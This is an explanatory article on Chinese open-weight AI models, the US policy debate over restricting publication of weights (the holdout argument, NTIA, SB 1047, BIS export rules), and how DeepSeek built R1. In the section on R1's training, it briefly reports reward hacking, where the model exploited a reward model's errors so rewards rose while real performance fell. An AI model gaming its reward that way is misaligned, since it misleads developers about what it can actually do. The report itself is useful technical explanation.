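# Chinese open-weight AI models and the limits of US restrictions on publishing weights

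## Open weights and the holdout argument

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to the models. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish theirs for anyone to download, and by 2026 some of these models were within months of the frontier, the most capable models at a given date. This has complicated an American dispute over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most capable models. Supporters of limits point to what a criminal or terrorist could do with the weights. Opponents reply that Chinese weights are already available, so restricting American ones wouldn't stop anyone from getting a capable model. Whether the opponents are right depends more on what Chinese companies and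 the Chinese government do than on US policy.

### What a release hands over

A developer trains a model by feeding it an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjusting its weights, which are numbers, until the model does what the developer wants. Everything the model has learned is stored in those weights, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in its July 2024 report on open weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. A file that size fits on an ordinary external drive. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware to run, but anyone with the file and the hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

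A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a partner. Customers use it through a website or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor the traffic, cut off an account, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model by training it further on their own data, but the weights still stay on those servers.

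An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models closed to outsiders to models whose weights, training data and code are all public without restrictions on use. Most well-known "open" models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, fall in between, with public weights but unpublished training data. Many also have licence conditions. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, required very large commercial users to display the model's name in their products. Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence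 forbade. The missing data and code hardly limit misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes weights and is therefore describing its own position. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a file down, which will stop many casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could be asked to remove it. A developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. People who hold the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer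 trained into the model, and no one has yet found a dependable way to prevent this.

Developers can release open weights more slowly, in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first had selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider access through an API, and released the full weights last. This approach gives a developer time to change its mind before the weights are released.

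### The case for a limit, and what "marginal risk" means

The case for limiting publication starts from this loss of control. A company that sells access can turn some customers away, whereas a published file reaches hobbyists, professional criminals and governments on the same day. Skill is less of a barrier than it looks, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for people who could never have done it themselves. (They add that the very largest models remain awkward for anyone without serious computing resources.)

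Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in a July 2026 statement that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones of misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He ranked this concern second, behind the fear that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks publishing weights is irrelevant to that danger. As an example of misuse, he wrote that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He called harmless open models a public good and, rather than a ban on open weights, asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

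More than 270 companies and organisations took the other side in an open letter that same month, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company's staff would miss. Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more remains an open question. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers benefit more, at least in the short term and for cybersecurity.

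Both sides mostly accept one way of framing the dispute, which is to ask about marginal risk: the added risk from releasing a model, compared with what people could already do with existing models and tools. NTIA gave the idea a strict form in 2024. To count as marginal, a risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is greater with public weights than it would be if the same kind of model stayed closed.
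- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as a search engine or a much smaller AI model.
- It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

Chinese models are relevant to the last condition. When OpenAI was preparing to publish its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models, but DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models of the time scored about as well. The release therefore added far less than the raw score suggests, although OpenAI concluded that publication could still contribute some new capability in this field.

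The choice of baseline matters a good deal when judging a limit on publishing weights. Comparing a new open-weight model with the best closed ones shows whether it gives the public anything they couldn't already rent, but the developer of a rented model can monitor its use and refuse requests. The relevant comparison is with weights people can already download, and each new Chinese release raises that baseline for everyone.

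The weak point of this approach is that if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises directly. NTIA similarly warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may emerge only once it is too late to do so.

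### The argument in premises

A holdout is a jurisdiction or developer that keeps publishing weights when others have agreed to stop or have received orders to. Holdouts need not be foreign. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish and another can publish its equivalent after barely testing it. The version that dominates the American debate is about countries, however, and it runs roughly like this:

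1. A US limit on publishing weights binds only people and companies that US law can reach.
2. Developers outside that reach publish weights of comparable capability.
3. Anyone who would have used the American weights, whether a start-up or a criminal, can switch to the foreign ones.
4. So the limit leaves dangerous capabilities as easy to obtain as before, and protects nobody.
5. Meanwhile it costs the United States business, research and influence, which pass to the countries that still publish.

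Commentators emphasize different parts of the holdout argument. In Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer argued in August 2026 that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models, which mostly supports the fifth step. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used Kimi K3 to argue against AI regulation in general, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The argument's premises do not support that broader conclusion. For example, a rule requiring companies to report accidents can still be useful even if a Chinese company is exempt from it.

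This reasoning predates AI, and US export law already allows for it. *Foreign availability described*, a provision in the export rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows officials to find a national-security control ineffective because foreigners can get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source in sufficient quantity. Whether the supply is sufficient is a real question for machine tools but hardly one for weights, since a single copy on a public server can supply the world.

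The remaining parts of the legal test, quality and source, correspond to two of the three facts on which the holdout argument depends. One is the capability lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The word "comparable" in premise 2 leaves this number unspecified. If the lag is zero, withholding an American model achieves nothing. *On Kimi K3*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives a median guess of six months for that model. If the lag is that long, keeping a frontier model closed keeps its abilities out of general circulation for about six months. Step 4 is then too strong and should say that the limit protects people for a while. Defenders might use those months, for instance, to repair software before attackers have the same tools.

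Another factor is how many independent foreign developers release such models. If only one company did, its decision to stop would make premise 2 false. With six competing for the same customers, one could stop with little effect.

The third factor is whether their governments will let them continue, and it can override the other two. If one government order can stop all six Chinese companies from publishing weights, they are not six separate holdouts. In October 2026, Beijing published draft export controls that cover model weights. The holdout argument therefore depends on a forecast about Chinese policy, which the people making the argument usually leave unstated.

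In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) also disputes that switching is easy. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach those companies whatever the nationality of the model. MacCarthy argues that a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary users would not bother to look for it. That seems right about ordinary users but much less convincing about the determined attackers who are the reason for the limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that closing access on its own moves the security problem to places where governments see less and can do less.

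MacCarthy's broader point is harder to dismiss. US law does not bind Chinese developers, so the remedy is an agreement with China. Even if all its premises are true, the holdout argument counts only against a limit that one country adopts alone. Amodei likewise wrote that safety testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. A Chinese official could make the holdout argument equally well, citing American publishers of weights as the reason not to restrain Chinese ones. If both governments accept the argument, neither will restrict the publication of weights.

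### Four different limits

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using phrases such as "restricting open models" for at least four different measures. The holdout argument applies differently to each.

The holdout argument was made with a ban on Americans publishing weights in mind. Such a ban would stop a US developer from posting a sufficiently capable model for download. It would also face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. An export control on open models would have much the same effect as a ban. Anything posted publicly is available to foreigners, so a developer could comply only by checking the identity of everyone who downloads the file, and an article in Just Security points out that this would destroy the core of open access.

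An export control on closed weights governs whether a company may send a copy of its unpublished weights to, say, a data centre in another country. The Biden administration adopted such a rule for certain closed models in January 2025, with an exclusion for published weights, and the Commerce Department announced its rescission that May. The holdout argument is weaker against this kind of control because no foreign developer is publishing those weights and the nearest substitute is some months behind. Theft is a more obvious way around the control than using a substitute.

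A control on foreign access to hosted models restricts who may send requests to them but leaves the weights where they are. The Commerce Department imposed such a control on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Premise 3 applies with some force here, because a foreign company that loses a hosted American model overnight has good reason to prefer a Chinese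 open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

Unlike limits on publishing weights, a ban on Americans using Chinese weights would restrict what comes into the country, and it would bind users instead of developers. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order as measures reportedly under discussion in July 2026. No blanket ban was in force as of 28 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Other governments have acted more narrowly. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule in July 2025.

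Combined with a publication limit, such a ban would stop law-abiding Americans from switching to Chinese models, but it would do little about misuse. Amodei argued that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, so the ban would mostly shield American AI companies from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios for *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Other reasons for a ban, such as censorship in the models' answers or reliance on a rival's technology, have nothing to do with keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

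Chip controls are another separate category, because they don't restrict publication. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced semiconductors and on remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Rules like this still matter to the holdout argument, because a Chinese developer with fewer chips may take longer to catch up, and the longer that takes, the less comparable the foreign weights in premise 2 become.

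## US policy on model weights before DeepSeek-R1

In 2023 and 2024, the open-weight models that worried American policymakers were mostly American. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and on 23 July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model so far, with 405 billion weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) to train it, and it scored slightly above OpenAI's closed GPT-4 Turbo on a standard exam-style test. Few people in Washington expected a Chinese equivalent soon. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI.

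The holdout argument was weaker before DeepSeek-R1 because its second premise, that foreign developers publish comparable weights, was doubtful. A US limit could have kept the next generation of open weights off the internet, but its supporters lacked evidence that those weights would do much harm.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that set a threshold of 10^26 operations for government review of new models. He also told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the consultation, received 332 comments and reported on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out.

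NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

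NTIA considered restricting open-weight models, monitoring them, or simply promoting openness, and it recommended monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its reasoning relied mainly on marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds. NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems posing a similar risk, and in mid-2024 it was hard to show that publication added much risk. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Dahlgren (2024) pointed to exercises on biological weapons in which teams with a language model did about as well as teams without one.

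NTIA wanted the government to monitor the risks by gathering evidence through audits, disclosures and its own research, to set benchmarks for judging that evidence, and to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to models. One thing to measure was the capability lag, the time between an ability appearing in leading closed models and in open ones. A long lag gives officials time to see what an ability does while a company still controls it. If the lag shrinks to a few weeks, officials who wait for evidence will have almost no time to act on it.

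NTIA named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as examples of organisations that publish weights. The list included a British company, Stability AI, and a French one, Mistral, but no Chinese company, although Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models since 2023. These were only examples, so the omission does not show that the agency thought Chinese models unimportant, but the list suggests which developers people had in mind.

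NTIA's method still applies to foreign models. Under its test, a strong Chinese release would weaken the case for restricting an equivalent American model, but it would also shorten the lag, giving officials less warning than they thought they had.

### California's SB 1047

The main attempt to put a legal duty on developers was California's Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. By August, Dahlgren was citing the bill as a sign that limits on open models were gaining support in legislatures.

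In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It did not ban open weights, but before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would have prohibited a public release.

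The duty would have been harder on a company that published weights than on one that sold access, because it extended to copies that other people had modified, as long as they had spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. A closed developer could have argued that it monitors its customers and bans the dangerous ones, but Meta would have had to argue that its model was safe enough even after strangers had removed the safeguards. If a model were sufficiently dangerous, that argument might be impossible to make honestly, and the bill would then have worked as a ban on publishing the model while still allowing the developer to sell access to it.

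Much of the opposition concerned a different provision, which required developers to be able to shut their models down, something they can't do to copies on other people's computers. Wiener narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but that August Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, still argued that a "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models. After the amendment, this objection looks weaker than the one about modified copies.

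The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His stated objection, which was unrelated to China, was that the bill's threshold singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The holdout argument applied to SB 1047 because a Chinese developer with no business in California could have ignored the law. But no Chinese company had published a model trained with anywhere near the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta hadn't either, as its largest Llama model had used a little over a third of that. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models, and Meta was among the companies most likely to publish one that large. A limit adopted by one government would probably have achieved more in 2024 than later, although the need for it was also hardest to prove then.

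### Was Llama helping China?

Another argument for limiting the publication of weights was that American companies were giving their technology to a rival. Chinese researchers did use Llama. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a project at the Harbin Institute of Technology that fine-tuned a small Llama model on Chinese medical knowledge, and similar work in traditional medicine and chemistry.

The case that attracted the most attention was ChatBIT, a military system built on Meta's Llama 2 13B, which Reuters reported on in November 2024. Its developers, who included researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and hoped to use it later for planning, training simulations and command decisions. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare. Meta's licence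 forbade such uses, but William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology saw no way to keep Chinese users from gaining access.

ChatBIT shows that open weights reach foreign militaries, but it is much weaker evidence that Llama gave the Chinese army something it could not otherwise have had. ChatBIT was built on Llama 2 13B, a small model that was more than a year old when ChatBIT was reported. A Chinese military laboratory looking for an open model in late 2024 could have used a Chinese one. Alibaba had by then released Qwen 2.5, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that its 72-billion-parameter version beat Llama 3.1 405B on several benchmarks, including one for mathematics.

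People also said that China's commercial developers depended on Llama. In November 2023, outside engineers noticed that Yi-34B, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, used essentially the same architecture as Llama. The company said that it had trained the weights itself. Developers can copy an architecture from a technical paper, so keeping Llama's weights private would not have prevented this. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's later export rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains that weights are valuable partly because architectures and code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer.

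*The Open-Weight Paradox* also repeats an estimate that 90% of Chinese AI models are fine-tuned versions of open ones. The figure is weak evidence of dependence on the United States, because it counts every minor adaptation as a model and the open models being adapted could be Chinese. Chinese developers could more plausibly have relied on US models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 newly allowed this, so a Chinese developer could have distilled Meta's best open model with permission.

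The claim that Chinese AI depended on Llama is in tension with the holdout argument. If Chinese developers needed American weights, a US limit would have slowed them down and left fewer comparable foreign weights for anyone to switch to. If they did not, Meta's releases were helping them less than its critics feared, but a US limit would also have achieved less. Dahlgren raised the second possibility in August 2024, asking whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if those left the market. Evidence from that year suggests that Chinese developers had depended on American weights to some extent, but that this dependence was fading quickly.

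### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule on exporting AI chips and model weights. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control specifically for AI model weights, under the classification number 4E091. BIS reasoned that sending an advanced model anywhere abroad, even to a trusted company in an allied country, increases the risk that someone will steal it or pass it on.

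WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out the conditions, which work as follows:

1. The control starts with closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning.
2. Exporting the weights of such a model requires a licence for every destination in the world. BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient was in a close ally, and it exempted many companies with headquarters in those allies.
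3. Published weights are exempt, however much computing power went into them.
4. A closed model is exempt if it is less powerful than the most powerful model with published weights. Training compute decides which of the two is more powerful.
5. A closed model built on published weights is exempt if the extra training stays below 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever is higher.

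Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS based its threshold on compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance. BIS believed that no existing model exceeded the threshold when the control was introduced. China's draft controls of October 2026 contain a similar threshold.

The third condition was deliberate. In the fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House promised that the rule would not in any way inhibit the publication of open weights. The security guidelines for approved foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), separately exempt intentional publication. WilmerHale cautions that whether a particular open-weight model counts as "published" depends on the terms of its licence.

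The fourth condition matters most for the holdout argument. Write C for the compute used to train a closed model and P for the compute used to train the largest published one. The weights of the closed model need a licence only if C is greater than 10^26 and is not below P. While P is small, the threshold stays at 10^26. Suppose, though, that someone publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Every closed model below that level then drops out of the control, with no decision by BIS. (The fifth condition prevents an odd result here. A company that added a little private training to the published model would otherwise need a licence, because its version would now be slightly above P.)

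*The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's explanation that someone planning to misuse AI has no incentive to divert a closed model when a more powerful one is already public. The rule thus relies on the third premise of the holdout argument, that people can switch. WilmerHale's summary mentions no requirement that the published model be American. As the exclusion is written, a Chinese company could remove US export controls from an American company's closed weights by publishing the weights of a more powerful model.

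BIS conceded that guarding a closed model's weights is pointless once an equally capable model is public. It still thought secrecy worth protecting for more capable models, which is consistent with the view that a lead of some months is valuable. The rule did not restrict publication, but forbidding an American company to publish a model that only equals one already public is hard to justify on the same grounds.

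Compute was a poor measure of whether an open model equaled a closed one. Dahlgren had already warned that such a threshold might fail to capture the abilities it was meant to regulate. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model published in December 2024, approached GPT-4 on several benchmarks. A standard rule of thumb, six operations per active weight for each training token, puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. An efficient developer could therefore publish a highly capable model without moving P, and BIS would go on controlling closed weights that offered a thief little advantage over published ones.

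The rule also complicates the first premise, that US law binds only Americans. BIS claimed jurisdiction over closed weights that foreigners trained in data centres abroad if those data centres relied on American chips or other controlled equipment. In principle, this covered a Chinese company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips and then sent the weights to another country, though it is unclear how BIS would have found out. Because BIS exempted published weights, it did not have to test whether it could stop a Chinese developer from posting weights for everyone.

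BIS was also restrained about API access to AI models. Its guidelines for approved foreign data centres did not prohibit them from offering it. The June 2026 order that forced Anthropic to switch off two hosted models was considerably more restrictive.

### The rescission that stayed unfinished

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It told its staff not to enforce the rule, so the control on model weights was never routinely enforced.

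The department had not legally removed the framework, though. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's watchdog agency, notes that one version of the announcement said the department had "announced" the rescission, while another said it had "initiated" the rescission. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. In May 2026, GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

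BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, with the stated aim of rescinding parts of the framework, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's mid-year review, found that the framework remained in the regulations but was still not being enforced. If the Commerce Department enforced the weight control as written, its coverage of American models would again depend partly on the largest published model, which could be Chinese.

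## DeepSeek-R1: how it was built and what its release showed

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued its control on closed weights, the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek posted the weights of R1 for anyone to download. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps a great deal with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its weights private. R1 did about as well as o1 on many tests.

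DeepSeek also explained in unusual detail how it made R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the underlying model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reasoning training. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. That version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, disclosed R1's training cost for the first time.

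### The base model

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights sit in small sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, about 5.5%, for each token, while a "dense" model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its weights.

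The selection happens separately in 58 of the model's 61 layers:

1. Each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from, plus a shared expert that processes every token.
2. A router scores how well the token matches each of the 256.
3. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token.
4. The layer adds their outputs together, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and adds the shared expert's output.

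Earlier designs used fewer, larger experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that splitting them into smaller ones gives the router more combinations for the same amount of arithmetic. For example, a router that chooses 2 of 64 experts has 2,016 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router can choose 8 of 256, which allows about 400 trillion combinations.

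A router can also send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained and their chips idle. Developers usually penalise this during training, which lowers quality somewhat. DeepSeek instead slightly adjusted each expert's score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. It also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed.

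Most of this built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts language models back to Google's GShard in 2020 and notes that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic but not memory use. Anyone running V3 or R1 has to load all 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek's sample instructions are written for 16 Nvidia H800 chips.

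### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward often comes from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without the examples or a second model. It gave V3-Base questions whose answers a program could check. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

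DeepSeek avoided using a second model to assign rewards because the model in training can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. It later saw this happen when it used such a model to reward helpfulness in R1. The rewards kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell.

The training algorithm was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i earns a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

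A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the required format, so the format reward adds the same amount to every answer and cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write the four correct answers and less likely to write the other twelve.

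If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model and slightly penalizes it for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which let the model change a great deal over a long training run.

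The older standard algorithm, PPO, uses an additional "value" model, often about as large as the model in training, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This is hard when the model may reverse itself several paragraphs later. GRPO drops the value model, which saves memory, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per question. GRPO's advantages were mostly lower cost and convenience, since PPO came close to it in DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model once the researchers had tuned PPO carefully. Researchers were still using the GRPO formula in 2026, for example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

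### What happened in R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. It measured the model's progress mainly on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It scored 86.7% when it answered each question 64 times and only its most common answer counted.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having seen examples chosen to teach this. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became frequent after about step 8,000, which DeepSeek presented as an "aha moment". However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both scores and lengths jumped, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

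It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was new. V3-Base had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI models, though it denies training R1 on reasoning copied from them. To test whether the method depended on such material, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without examples from o1. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the model, and Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Science News that conclusions about that would be premature (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*).

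### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, wrote reasoning that was hard to follow and did poorly at following instructions. DeepSeek made R1 by going back to V3-Base and training it in four stages:

1. **Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.** DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more readable style. Fine-tuning on these improved the model's ability to follow instructions, but its AIME score was only 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's.
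2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This was much like R1-Zero's training, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The AIME score recovered to 74.0%.
3. **Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.** The stage-two model wrote many solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
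4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** DeepSeek combined the checkable rewards with two models that judged helpfulness and safety. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use encouraged the model to exploit them.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, less than two points above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model judges answers to general requests, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%. R1-Zero could already reason, and the later training stages mostly made it a model that people would want to use.

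DeepSeek then distilled R1 into six smaller models by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 examples. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly. Even the smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although it was much worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions.

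These small models matter for any limit on publishing weights because they run on much cheaper hardware than R1, which needs a rack of expensive chips. Once R1 was public, anyone could transfer some of its reasoning ability to such a model. Two of DeepSeek's distilled models combined Chinese training data with weights that an American company published.

### R1 against o1

The comparison that made R1 famous was with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, which are percentages except for Codeforces:

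| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces rating | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
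| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

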